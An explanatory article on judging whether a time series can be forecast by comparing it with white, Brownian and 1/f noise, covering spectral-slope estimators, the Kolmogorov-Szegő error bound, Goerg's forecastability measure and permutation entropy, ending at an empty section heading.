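# Testing whether a time series is predictable by comparing it with white, Brownian and other coloured noise

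## What predictability means and why series are compared with noise

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive times, such as an exchange rate at the close of each trading day, the voltage distortion on a power line each week, or the size of an animal population each year. To forecast it is to estimate later values from earlier ones. Some series can be forecast much better than others, but a plot is a poor guide to which ones, because people readily see patterns in pure chance. Some analysts therefore check, before they build a model, whether a record looks like noise, meaning a series that chance produces under a known rule. The term comes from sound, and Nau (2014), in *Principles and risks of forecasting*, points out that noisy data sound like audible noise when played through a loudspeaker. Mathematicians know how well the standard kinds of noise can be forecast, so a close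 resemblance to one of them seems to show, before any model is built, how well the record can be forecast.

By testing for predictability, an analyst hopes to save effort. Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*, compared eight forecasting models on 2,807 weekly series of electrical measurements from the German transmission grid. The simplest model repeated the value from the same week a year earlier and had an average percentage error of 18.83%. The best model lowered this to 17.63% and did better than the simplest on 72% of the series. A grid engineer cannot tell from these figures whether any model could halve the error. Feistel and colleagues note that a large forecast error does not show whether the model is inadequate or the series is inherently hard to predict.

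### The ceiling and the score

Researchers distinguish intrinsic predictability, the best accuracy that any method could reach from given information, from realised predictability, the accuracy that a particular model did reach on data not used to fit it. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap between them to judge whether more work on the method is worthwhile. Such work may improve accuracy if intrinsic predictability is far above the best existing score, but not if the two are nearly equal, even when the score is poor.

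The usual way to put a number on the ceiling resembles the R² of linear regression:

R² = 1 − (smallest achievable mean squared error) / (variance of the quantity)

In *Measuring Predictability*, Diebold and Kilian credit this measure, R², to the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold. It runs from 0, where the best forecast does no better than the long-run mean, to 1, where the forecast is perfect. Suppose a quantity has variance 4 and the best forecast leaves a mean squared error of 3. R² is then 25%, but the typical error falls by only about 13%, from 2 to about 1.73.

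No one can observe the ceiling on predictability directly, but a model's score on fresh data gives a lower bound, apart from sampling luck. If a model removes 30% of the variance, the ceiling is at least about 30%. A model's failure doesn't give an upper bound, which requires assumptions about the process that produced the series. Comparing the series with noise is one way to supply those assumptions.

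*The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series* (Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues, 2019) treats the ceiling on predictability as an absolute property of a system, whereas *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) defines it relative to a declared set of information, so it is not a property of the series alone. Catt's definition suits the analyst better, because adding temperature readings to a record of electricity demand can raise the ceiling without changing the demand data. Even Pennekamp and colleagues accept that measurement error destroys usable information and that repeated measurements can recover some of it.

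### Four choices that fix the number

R² has no value until the analyst has chosen a target, an information set, a horizon and a loss.

A forecast may target the level of a series (the recorded value itself), its increment (the change from one value to the next), the direction of that change, or the variance of future values. Some of these can be much easier to forecast than others, even within the same series.

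Predictability depends just as much on the information used. Diebold and Kilian remark that "Are exchange rates predictable?" is a question about how useful some body of information is for forecasting them. Hendry (2011), in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, defines a variable as unpredictable with respect to an information set if its probability distribution given that information equals its distribution without it. Under this strong condition, the information improves neither the forecast of the mean nor the forecast of the variance. In other cases, it may improve one but not the other.

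Predictability depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. In a series where each value equals a fixed fraction φ of the previous value plus a fresh random shock, the best forecast j steps ahead has an R² of φ^(2j). With φ = 0.3, that gives 9% one step ahead and under 1% two steps ahead. With φ = 0.95, it gives 90% at one step, 36% at ten and 5% at thirty. Predictability can also rise again at longer horizons. Catt works through a seasonal series resembling monthly data, in which the latest value alone removes 25% of the variance one step ahead, less than 0.1% six steps ahead, and 64% twelve steps ahead, when the same season returns. A single predictability score for that series would not show the horizons at which a model is useful.

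The loss is the penalty the analyst assigns to an error. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, so R² reflects only knowledge about the mean. Logarithmic loss scores the whole forecast distribution. The most that the information set can reduce this loss is the mutual information between that set and the future value, an identity that Catt takes from the climate scientist Timothy DelSole. For Gaussian series the two measures agree, since the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − R²); an R² of 9% corresponds to 0.047 nats, the unit of information under natural logarithms. For other series they can differ. For example, when past data reveal the likely size of the next move but not its sign, R² is zero but the mutual information is positive.

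### White noise and its running sum

Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* gives the usual definition of a stationary series as one whose mean, variance and autocorrelation stay constant over time. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps. White noise is a stationary series whose autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero shift. Analysts who count rank orders need to assume that the values are independent, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

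Repeated throws of a four-sided die with faces −2, −1, 1 and 2 produce white noise with mean 0 and variance 2.5. Suppose ten throws give the shocks below, and we keep a running total.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Running sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The running sum of independent shocks is a random walk, or Brownian noise. It is not stationary, because each throw adds 2.5 to the variance of the total. The range of plausible positions therefore keeps widening, and the walk has no long-run mean to return to. Its increments, however, are the shocks themselves, which are stationary. Bandt (2019), in *Order patterns, their variation and change points in financial time series*, stresses that this weaker property is useful because a process with stationary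 increments can wander without limit and still have stable statistics for its ups and downs.

A martingale, which is more general than a random walk, is a series whose expected next value, given its past, equals its present value. Every random walk without a steady drift is a martingale, but in a martingale the size of the shocks may change in a predictable way. In the 2,669 daily dollar–euro rates from January 1999 to August 2009 studied in Nau's *Notes on the random walk model* (2014), the increments have an average close to zero (0.6 standard errors away) and no systematic autocorrelation. The level therefore looks like a random walk, but calm and turbulent periods alternate. Nau's forecast for four weeks ahead is the last value, 1.418, whichever years are used for the estimate, but its 95% interval runs from 1.350 to 1.486 with the volatility of the whole decade and from 1.306 to 1.530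 with the volatility since 2008. An analyst therefore has almost nothing to model in the mean of this series but plenty to model in its risk.

### The mean and the last value

For white noise, the best forecast under squared error is the mean, because earlier values carry no information about the next one. For a random walk, it is the last value, because the next position is the present one plus a shock that averages zero. Swapping these rules increases the error in the ten-throw example. Forecasting steps 2 to 10 of the shocks with their known mean of 0 gives a mean squared error of 2.67, while repeating the previous shock gives 6.78. For the running sum, repeating the last value also gives 2.67, since the errors are the same shocks. Forecasting the sum with its own average of 3.6 gives 3.74, even though that average is calculated with hindsight, after the tenth throw. Over a longer walk,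 the average would usually do much worse.

The level of a random walk is easy to forecast in one sense, but its increments are impossible to forecast from the same information. Hendry's general explanation is that unpredictability survives a transformation of values at one moment, but not one that combines values from different moments, as a running sum does.

The usual formula for R² can't measure how predictable the level of a random walk is, because a random walk has no fixed variance to put in the denominator. Diebold and Kilian replace the variance with the mean squared error of a forecast for a longer horizon, k steps ahead. In a random walk, the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon, so predictability at j steps relative to k steps is 1 − j/k. (The standard error grows with the square root of the horizon, which Nau calls the "square root of time" rule.)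 With k = 40, the level's predictability is 97.5% one step ahead and 90% four steps ahead. Predictability can fall much faster in real series. For quarterly private investment in the United States, Diebold and Kilian estimated it at close to 80% one quarter ahead and only 20% four quarters ahead, again with k = 40.

White noise is more predictable than a random walk when forecasts are judged against a different reference, the assumption of no change. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil used this reference when he divided a forecast's error by the error of assuming no change. No forecast of a random walk can improve on that assumption. For white noise, forecasting the mean instead of repeating the last value halves the error variance.

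| Series | Best forecast | Gain over a forecast made 40 steps ahead | Gain over the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, or the increments of a random walk | The mean | 0% | 50% |
| Level of a random walk | The last value | 97.5% | 0% |

The direction of the next change is easier to predict in independent noise than in a random walk. In independent noise with a continuous distribution, a high value will probably be followed by a lower one. Forecasting a fall whenever the present value is above the median, and a rise whenever it is below, is right three times in four. For a symmetric random walk, the same kind of forecast is right half the time. Calling a series "unpredictable" is therefore meaningful only when the target and the reference forecast are specified.

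A forecast can look accurate on a chart without predicting how the series will change. In Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, one-step forecasts from a random walk model follow exactly the same path as the data, one period late. They correlate almost perfectly with the level of the series but don't show which way it will move next. Researchers therefore often require a model to forecast better than the last value does, a custom that is strongest in exchange-rate research. This is difficult but possible. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange Rate Predictability Fact or Fiction?*, collected 8,413 published forecast errors and found that some models succeed, in particular linear ones that tie the rate to relative price levels. Franses (2019) argues that in many cases a better benchmark than the last value is an IMA(1,1) model, which lets the increments depend partly on the previous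 shock.

### Brownian noise in finance, 1/f noise in physics

The use of Brownian motion as the standard comparison in finance comes from Louis Bachelier's 1900 thesis on speculation. According to *Louis Bachelier on the Centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation* (Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues, 2000), Bachelier began from the principle that "the expectation of the speculator is zero", which amounts to assuming that prices are a martingale. He then treated the price as the limit of ever finer random walks and obtained a Gaussian distribution whose variance grows in proportion to time.

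Bandt explains that if today's return helped to predict tomorrow's, speculators would trade on the link until it disappeared. This argument applies only to dependence that someone can profit from, and it doesn't imply that volatility stays constant. Bandt acknowledges that Brownian motion leaves out changing volatility and understates how often very large returns occur.

Physicists and engineers deal with a wider range of noises. They describe a series by its power spectrum, which shows how much of the variance comes from slow and fast fluctuations, and they call a random series coloured noise if its power varies with frequency f as 1/f^α. Doubling the frequency leaves the power of white noise unchanged (α = 0), halves that of pink noise (α = 1) and quarters that of Brownian noise (α = 2). Pink noise occurs in electronic components, where engineers call it flicker noise. Specialists in precise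 clocks routinely identify which noise dominates a record, because the type of noise determines how timing errors build up. Physicists and engineers use the noises as a scale on which to place a series, whereas a financial analyst more often has one model to accept or reject.

Analysts make the comparison with two kinds of diagnostic. Spectral diagnostics measure how steeply power falls as frequency rises. The exponent α, called the spectral slope, is read from a graph with logarithmic axes. Ordinal diagnostics ignore the sizes of the values and count their rank orders in short runs. In the running sum above, the stretches 1, 0, 2 and 4, 3, 5 count as the same pattern, a dip followed by a new high.

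## The slope of the power spectrum and the forecast skill it implies

A sum of sine waves can reproduce any record of equally spaced values exactly. In a record of n values, the slowest wave completes one cycle over the record, the next completes two, and the fastest completes one cycle every two steps. The power spectrum shows how much of the variance of the series lies at each of these frequencies.

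For a stationary series, the definition of the power spectral density uses the autocovariances γ(k), the covariances between values k steps apart:

S(λ) = (1/2π) Σₖ γ(k) e^(−ikλ), for λ from −π to π

Here λ is the frequency in radians per step, so a cycle of p steps has λ = 2π/p. The area under S is the variance of the series. For white noise with variance σ², every γ(k) except γ(0) is zero, and S is the constant σ²/2π.

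An analyst with one record does not know the autocovariances and has to estimate S. The usual starting point is the periodogram, which measures how strongly the record x₁, …, xₙ correlates with a wave that completes j cycles:

I(λⱼ) = (1/2πn) |Σₜ xₜ e^(−iλⱼt)|², with λⱼ = 2πj/n

The periodogram is very erratic. For the ten throws of the four-sided die, the five values of 2πI are 0.46, 1.78, 0.24, 8.72 and 0.10, although the true value is 2.5 at every frequency. A longer record does not make it less erratic, because it adds frequencies without making the estimate at any of them more precise.

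Averaging makes the estimated spectrum less noisy. Welch's method cuts the record into overlapping segments, fades each segment out towards its ends, and averages the segments' periodograms. *Log-average periodogram estimator of the memory parameter* (2007) shows that averaging before taking logarithms also reduces the variance of the fitted slope. But segments of 100 values cannot resolve cycles longer than 100 steps, and the slowest cycles often distinguish one coloured noise from another.

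To get from a record to a fitted α, an analyst would:

1. subtract the mean, after first taking increments if the level wanders like a random walk;
2. compute the periodogram or the Welch average;
3. choose a range of frequencies;
4. plot the logarithm of power against the logarithm of frequency and fit a straight line, whose slope is −α;
5. estimate the uncertainty of α, and add 2 to it if the fit used increments but the question concerns the level.

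For the die throws, a line through all five points gives α = 0.12. This is close to the true value of 0 only by luck, since the same fit without the highest frequency gives α = −1.29.

### Three names for one exponent

Researchers often report the Hurst exponent h or a memory parameter d instead of α. The Hurst exponent describes fractional Brownian motion, a Gaussian process whose typical displacement after t steps grows as t^h. Ordinary Brownian motion has h = 0.5. A rise tends to be followed by another rise when h is above 0.5 and by a fall when h is below 0.5. The increments of fractional Brownian motion form a stationary series called fractional Gaussian noise, whose spectrum behaves as λ^(1−2h) at low frequencies λ (Csanády, Nagy and Lukács, 2025, *whittlehurst*).

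The parameter d comes from fractional differencing, which Vera-Valdés (2024), in *LongMemory.jl*, describes as a weighted sum of past shocks. With d = 0 only the current shock counts. With d = 1 every past shock has weight 1, which makes the series a random walk. With d = 0.3 the weights are 1, 0.3, 0.195, 0.150 and so on, falling so slowly that very old shocks still matter a little. The three parameters are related as follows:

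- fractional Gaussian noise: α = 2h − 1
- fractional Brownian motion: α = 2h + 1
- fractionally differenced noise: α = 2d

| Series | α | d | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Persistent fractional Gaussian noise | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fractional Brownian motion with reversing increments | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Brownian noise | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fractional Brownian motion with persistent increments | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

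White noise and Brownian noise have the same h, because h describes both a motion and its increments. A reported Hurst exponent of 0.5 is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst says whether the recorded values are the motion or the increments. Pink noise (α = 1) is on the border between the nonstationary motions and the stationary increments, where the variance of the stationary family becomes infinite.

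### Choosing the frequencies

Real series seldom follow one power law at all frequencies. In the earlier example, where each value equals 0.95 times the previous one plus a fresh shock, the local slope of the spectrum is α = 0.07 for cycles of about 630 steps, 0.97 for cycles of about 126 steps and 1.93 for cycles of about 21 steps. An analyst could therefore report white, pink or Brownian noise, depending on the range of frequencies used in the fit.

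Econometricians usually want to estimate how the spectrum behaves at the lowest frequencies, and their two standard estimators use only the m lowest frequencies. John Geweke and Susan Porter-Hudak proposed the first, the log-periodogram regression, in 1983. It is essentially the straight-line fit above, but often with log|2 sin(λ/2)| in place of log λ. The substitution accounts for the series being recorded at discrete times, which makes the power of a random walk at the highest frequency about 2.5 times what a pure 1/λ² line would predict.

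Hans Künsch's local Whittle estimator, from 1987, finds the d that minimises

R(d) = ln[(1/m) Σⱼ λⱼ^(2d) I(λⱼ)] − (2d/m) Σⱼ ln λⱼ

Multiplying the periodogram by λ^(2d) flattens it if d is right. Apart from a constant, R(d) is the logarithm of the ratio of the rescaled periodogram's arithmetic mean to its geometric mean. The two means are equal only when all the values are equal, so minimising R(d) gives the d that makes the rescaled periodogram as flat as possible.

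For stationary series in large samples, the standard error of α is about 1.28/√m for the log-periodogram regression and 1/√m for local Whittle, where m is the number of frequencies used. The number of frequencies therefore matters more than the number of observations. In *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration*, Blevins (2025) simulated records of 500 values and used 56 frequencies. The local Whittle estimates of α had a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with 0.13 from the large-sample formula.

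Raising m reduces this scatter but brings in higher frequencies, where the power law may fail. *Moment bounds for non-linear functionals of the periodogram* (2008) shows that, under suitable conditions, the mean squared error of the log-periodogram estimate has the form a·m⁴/n⁴ + b/m. The first term is the squared bias from including frequencies that are too high, and the second is the variance. Their sum is smallest when m grows as n^(4/5). Measurement noise changes this rule because it adds a constant to the spectrum, which masks the slope at high frequencies. For noisy measurements of fractional noise, *Best attainable rates of convergence for the estimation of the memory parameter* (2009) gives n^(4d/(4d+1)) as the best order for m. If n = 1,000 and d = 0.3, the best m drops from about 250 to about 43, ignoring the constants in both rules.

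An analyst who assumes that one model holds at every frequency can estimate the slope much more accurately. Csanády and colleagues fitted the complete spectrum of fractional Gaussian noise to simulated data and had a typical error in h of 0.057 with 128 values and 0.019 with 1,024. The corresponding errors in α are twice as large. Rescaled-range analysis, the oldest method of estimating h, had a typical error of 0.109 with 1,024 values. But these tests used data that followed the model exactly. On real series, estimates can differ by far more than any standard error. Blevins applied six local Whittle estimators to French inflation and obtained values of d from 0.12 to 0.80, or α from 0.24 to 1.6.

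The regression's standard error can also mislead, because it does not reveal bias in the fitted exponent. *Novikov-Magnus Master Equation for Driven Quantum Systems under Classical Correlated Noise* (2026) reports that the exponent fitted to simulated 1/f noise was too low when the average included few records. Repeating the complete fit on many simulated records reveals such a bias.

### The spectrum of a single path

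Textbooks define the spectrum as an average over infinitely many records, but an analyst usually has only one. In *Power spectral density of a single Brownian trajectory*, Krapf, Marinari and colleagues (2018) derived the exact probability distribution of the spectrum of one Brownian path. At all but the lowest frequencies, the path's spectrum equals the average spectrum, which falls as 1/f², multiplied by a random amplitude whose distribution does not depend on frequency. An analyst can therefore recover the exponent from one sufficiently long path.

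The height of the spectrum, unlike its slope, varies randomly from track to track. The random amplitude has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √5/2, or about 1.12, and its probability density is highest at zero. Krapf and colleagues checked the result on 150 tracks of polystyrene beads, 1.2 micrometres across, drifting in water. The five individual tracks they plotted followed the 1/f² law, and the amplitudes had the predicted distribution.

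*Local Whittle estimation in nonstationary and unit root cases*, by Phillips and Shimotsu (2004), helps to explain why the height varies so much. The Fourier transform treats a record as if it repeated for ever, which adds an artificial jump from the last value back to the first. At low frequencies, the shocks and this jump contribute equal power, on average, to the transform of a random walk. The contribution from the shocks varies from frequency to frequency, so a fit over many frequencies averages the variation out. The jump, however, raises the whole line by an amount that depends on where the path ended. The variance of the increments is therefore a better measure of the size of the shocks, and for 1,000 Gaussian shocks it is accurate to about 4.5%.

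Sampling narrows the usable range of frequencies further. Krapf and colleagues give limits within which the spectrum of a sampled path stays close to the ideal law. With a tolerance of 1% and a record of 1,000 values, only the frequencies from about j = 7 to j = 55, out of 500, fall within these limits. Krapf and colleagues warn that splitting a record into segments, as in Welch's method, shrinks this range, and they leave open whether the benefit of averaging over segments outweighs the loss.

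The artificial jump distorts the spectrum more when the increments are persistent. Krapf, Lukat and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis to fractional Brownian motion in *Spectral content of a single non-Brownian trajectory*. For h below 0.5, the spectrum of a single path falls as 1/f^(2h+1), as expected. For h above 0.5, it falls as 1/f² whatever the value of h, and its height depends on the length of the record. They call this 1/f² law "deceptive". Their data included tracks of vacuoles moving inside an amoeba, with h of about 0.67. The relation α = 2h + 1 would give a slope of 2.33, but the theory for a finite path gives 2, which matched the measured tracks.

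Both econometric estimators have the same weakness. Phillips and Shimotsu proved that the local Whittle estimate of α converges to 2 whenever the true value is above 2 or the series contains a strong enough trend. (Trends and breaks distort slopes in other ways too.) A raw slope of 2 may therefore come from Brownian noise, from a smoother and more forecastable motion, or from a trend. To deal with this, they took increments, estimated d and added 1 to it, which is the same as adding 2 to α. Blevins also discusses tapering, which removes the jump by fading the record out at its ends, but in simulated records of 500 values even the mildest taper raised the variance of the estimate by about 60%.

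### From the spectrum to the forecast error

For a stationary series, the spectrum determines exactly how well a linear forecast can do. The result, which Bingham (2011), in *Szegö's Theorem and its Probabilistic Descendants*, traces through the work of Gábor Szegő and Andrey Kolmogorov, is that the best linear forecast from the infinite past has a one-step error variance of

v = 2π exp[(1/2π) ∫ ln S(λ) dλ], with the integral running from −π to π

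In words, the variance of a series is the ordinary average of 2πS over all frequencies, and the one-step error variance is its geometric average. A geometric average is never larger than an ordinary one, and the two are equal only if the spectrum is flat. One-step R² is therefore a measure of unevenness:

R² = 1 − (geometric average of 2πS) / (ordinary average of 2πS)

Suppose 2πS is 4 at the lower half of the frequencies and 1 at the upper half. The variance is 2.5, the geometric average is √(4 × 1) = 2, and R² is 20%. It would still be 20% if the halves changed places, because a series that tends to reverse at each step can be as forecastable as one that tends to persist. (*Distances between power spectral densities* adds that the harmonic average, here 1.6, is the error variance for filling in a missing value when the later values are known as well.)

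The formula follows from writing a stationary series as the current shock plus a weighted sum of past shocks, leaving aside any component that the remote past determines exactly. The best linear forecast includes the weighted past shocks, so its error is the current shock. The weights act as a filter on white noise, amplifying some frequencies and damping others. When a filter of this kind has a first weight of 1, as here, the logarithms of its gains average to zero over all frequencies. The average log spectrum of the series therefore equals the log of the shocks' flat spectrum, and exponentiating it gives the variance of the shocks.

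For fractionally differenced noise the calculation has a closed form. The spectrum is

S(λ) = (σ²/2π) |2 sin(λ/2)|^(−2d)

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. The average of ln|2 sin(λ/2)| over all frequencies is zero, so the one-step error variance is σ². The variance of the series is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which equals σ² Γ(1−2d)/Γ(1−d)². Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. Therefore

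R² = 1 − Γ(1−d)²/Γ(1−2d), for d below 0.5

With α = 0.6, for instance, d is 0.3, Γ(0.7)² is 1.685 and Γ(0.4) is 2.218, so R² = 1 − 0.760 = 24%.

| α | d | R² from the whole past | R² from the last value alone | Reduction in typical error, whole past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 9.0% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 24.0% | 18.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 51.7% | 44.4% | 30.5% |

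Most of the skill in forecasting one step ahead comes from the last value, even though these series have long memories. As α approaches 1, R² approaches 100% because the variance in its denominator grows without limit while the error variance remains σ².

The table holds only if the series is fractionally differenced noise at every frequency. The formula gives all frequencies equal weight, whereas the log-periodogram and local Whittle estimators use only the lowest ones, so the slope they fit can give a badly wrong estimate of forecast skill. The series with a coefficient of 0.95 has a slope near 0 at the lowest frequencies, as white noise does, yet its one-step R² is 90%. Two standard models with the same α also differ in forecast skill. At α = 0.6, forecasting fractional Gaussian noise from its last value alone gives an R² of 26.6%, which is more than forecasting fractionally differenced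 noise from its whole past gives. Measurement error raises the spectrum by a constant, and the error of forecasting the next reading then cannot fall below the variance of the measurement error, as a proof in *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows.

Achieving the smallest possible error requires a way to compute the forecast. When the quantity of interest is hidden in noise, engineers usually extract it with a Wiener or Kalman filter. Kryhin, Mouzykantskii and Sudhir (2026), in *Forecasting in the presence of scale-free noise*, point out that the standard derivations of these filters require spectra that are ratios of polynomials in frequency, which rules out noise with a fractional exponent. They give an algorithm without this restriction and prove that its approximations converge to the best linear filter.

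### Slopes near 2

For a series with α near 2, the formula applies to the increments rather than the level, because the level has no fixed variance. Taking increments multiplies the spectrum by |2 sin(λ/2)|², which lowers α by 2. A level with α = 1.8 therefore has increments with α = −0.2 and d = −0.1, and one with α = 2.2 has increments with α = 0.2 and d = 0.1.

| α of the level | α of the increments | Forecastable share of increment variance | Reduction in typical error |
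|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9% | 1.0% |

When α is close to 2, the forecastable share is roughly 0.41 × (α − 2)², so a small departure from Brownian noise helps a linear forecaster very little. If the level follows either power law at every frequency, the last value forecasts nearly as well as the best linear model.

Departures of this size are also hard to detect. The local Whittle estimator needs about 100 frequencies to separate a slope of 1.8 from 2 by two standard errors. If the analyst follows Blevins's simulations and sets m to n^0.65, this takes about 1,200 observations, or nearly five years of daily market data, while the more cautious choice of m = √n takes 10,000. With 500 observations and the scatter that Blevins found, an estimate of exactly 2 has a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.3. Over that interval, the forecastable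 share of the increments ranges from 0 to about 5%. Estimating the slope can therefore rule out large gains from this kind of long memory, but not small ones.

### Spectral entropy and Goerg's measure

Another way of scoring a spectrum avoids fitting a slope. Dividing S by the variance gives a function f(λ) that is never negative and has an area of 1, just like a probability density. Its Shannon entropy, the spectral entropy, is largest when the spectrum is flat:

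Hₛ = −∫ f(λ) ln f(λ) dλ, with a maximum of ln 2π

In *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)*, Goerg (2012) turned this into a measure of forecastability:

Ω = 1 − Hₛ/ln 2π

White noise has Ω = 0, and any unevenness in the spectrum raises Ω. Goerg estimates it from a Welch-type average, using a version for discrete frequencies that has a maximum of 1, reached by a pure sine wave. In Goerg's examples, daily returns of the S&P 500 share index score lowest, tree-ring widths come next, and monthly temperatures in Nottingham score highest. The measure requires no forecasting model and is still used. *Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series* (Shu and Lampos, 2026) includes it among the baselines for a new measure.

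Both Ω and the Kolmogorov-Szegő formula indicate greater predictability when the spectrum is uneven, but Ω weights each frequency by its power, so a few strong low frequencies can dominate the score, as happens with a random walk. An ideal 1/f² spectrum scores about 0.5 on the discrete version of Ω for a record of 100 values, 0.66 for 1,000 and 0.75 for 10,000. The score rises with record length even though the process is the same, a sign that the measure is being used outside its domain. Goerg defines Ω only for stationary series, which excludes random walks.

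A stationary series close to a random walk has a high Ω, even though little of its increments can be forecast. If each value is φ times the previous one plus a shock, the original, continuous version of Ω equals −ln(1−φ²)/ln 2π, which grows without limit as φ approaches 1. The forecastable share of the increments is (1−φ)/2, which falls to zero.

| φ | R² of the level | Ω of the level | R² of the increments |
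|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.05 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 1.27 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2.13 | 0.5% |

As φ approaches 1, the level becomes easier to forecast relative to its own long-run variance, while the increments become impossible to forecast. A random walk therefore has a high Ω even though its increments can't be forecast. An analyst who wants a better forecast than the last value should calculate Ω for the increments, which is 0 for a random walk.

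Ω also does not depend on the forecast horizon. It depends on how evenly power is spread across frequencies but not on which frequencies have the most, so a slowly varying series and a rapidly alternating one can have the same Ω even if their predictability declines at different rates as the horizon lengthens.

### Phase and nonlinear structure

Each wave in the sum that reproduces a record has a size and a phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts. The periodogram keeps only the sizes, so very different series can have the same spectrum. Some statistical tests exploit this by scrambling the phases of a record.

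For a Gaussian series, the mean and spectrum fix every probability, so the best linear forecast is also the best forecast of any kind. Goerg acknowledges that Ω relies on this. Outside the Gaussian case, a nonlinear method may do better than the spectrum implies. *Fundamental Limits of Prediction, Generalization, and Recursion* (2020) derives a lower limit on the error of any method. For squared error, this limit is the Kolmogorov-Szegő value reduced by a factor that depends on how far the series is from Gaussian. Half a bit of non-Gaussianity per value halves the limit on error variance. But the reduced limit doesn't prove that a better forecast exists, because independent non-Gaussian shocks also reduce it, and no method can forecast them.

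The logistic map is an extreme example of a predictable series with a flat spectrum. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and each value x is followed by 4x(1−x). For typical starting values the series looks erratic, and its autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero shift, so its spectrum is flat. By every measure in this section it is white noise, with α = 0, Ω = 0 and a linear R² of 0. Yet anyone who knows the rule and the present value can calculate the next one exactly. Daily changes in the dollar–euro rate are a milder example, since past changes help to forecast the size of the next one but not its sign.

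## Ordinal patterns and permutation entropy in white and Brownian noise

Unlike the spectrum, a count of rank orders can separate the logistic map from independent noise. The map never produces two falls in a row, whereas independent noise does so in an average of one in six windows of three values. Amigó, Dale and Tempesta (2021), in *Complexity-Based Permutation Entropies*, use the term "forbidden pattern" for a rank order that a process can never produce. Bandt and Pompe (2002), in *Permutation Entropy*, condensed the counts of all rank orders into a single number.

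### Ranking seven numbers

Bandt and Pompe illustrate their method with the series 4, 7, 9, 10, 6, 11, 3. The analyst slides a window of D = 3 values along the series and replaces each value with its rank inside the window, from 1 for the smallest to 3 for the largest. The ranks in each window form its ordinal pattern.

| Window | Pattern | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9 | 123 | Two rises |
| 7, 9, 10 | 123 | Two rises |
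| 9, 10, 6 | 231 | A rise, then a larger fall |
| 10, 6, 11 | 213 | A fall, then a larger rise |
| 6, 11, 3 | 231 | A rise, then a larger fall |

Patterns 123 and 231 each have a frequency of 2/5, and 213 has 1/5. The other three possible patterns do not occur. Permutation entropy is the Shannon entropy of these frequencies divided by the largest value it could take, ln D!:

H = −(1/ln D!) Σ p ln p

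For the seven numbers, H = 1.055/1.792 = 0.589. H is 0 when every window has the same pattern, as in a steady rise, and 1 when all D! patterns are equally frequent. Five windows can contain at most five of the six patterns, so H could not have exceeded 0.898 here. Short records bias H downwards for this reason.

The analyst chooses the order D and the lag τ. With D = 3 and τ = 2, the same series gives the windows (4, 9, 6), (7, 10, 11) and (9, 6, 3). A record of n values yields n − (D−1)τ windows. Bandt and Pompe recommend an order between 3 and 7. The number of windows should be much larger than D!, which is 6 at D = 3 but 5,040 at D = 7.

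In one demonstration they tracked H through four seconds of recorded speech, using stretches of 512 samples (46 milliseconds). H was close to 1 in background noise and unvoiced sounds, and dropped during voiced sounds. H is well suited to this task because it requires distinguishing a noise-like signal from a more regular one, not forecasting.

### What ranking keeps and what it loses

A strictly increasing transformation preserves every rank, so it does not change H. Prices give the same H as their logarithms, and a badly calibrated instrument gives the same H as a good one, provided that both read higher when the quantity is higher. A single outlier affects at most D windows, regardless of its size.

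Ranking also works directly on a random walk. A pattern depends only on the increments inside its window, so the windows 4, 7, 9 and 104, 107, 109 have the same pattern. Sinn and Keller (2018) point out in *Estimation of ordinal pattern probabilities in fractional Brownian motion* that the patterns are therefore stationary whenever the increments are. This gives H a definite value for the level of a random walk, unlike the ordinary R² and Goerg's Ω.

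Ordinal patterns discard all information about amplitude, so the windows 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 both count as 123. Bandt and Pompe point out that, as a result, adding independent noise to a constant series raises H from 0 to 1, no matter how faint the noise is. A record of a steady voltage with random flicker in the sixth decimal place would therefore have the same H as pure noise.

Fadlallah, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Weighted-permutation entropy*, proposed a repair. They give each window a weight w equal to the variance of the D values in it, and replace the plain frequency of each pattern with its share of the total weight:

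weighted frequency of a pattern = (sum of w over the windows with that pattern) / (sum of w over all windows)

Weighted permutation entropy is the entropy of these shares. In the seven-number series, the window 6, 11, 3 has 45% of the total weight because its values vary so widely. Weighting raises the share of pattern 231 from 40% to 57%, reduces that of 123 from 40% to 24%, and lowers the normalised entropy from 0.589 to 0.547.

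Fadlallah and colleagues tested weighted permutation entropy on 1,000 values of white noise containing one large impulse. It fell sharply in the stretches that included the impulse, while ordinary permutation entropy hardly changed. However, weighting brings back some of the problems that ranking had removed. A single spike can dominate the result, and transformations other than shifting or rescaling the data can change it, so prices and their logarithms can have different weighted entropies.

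### Reference values for the noises

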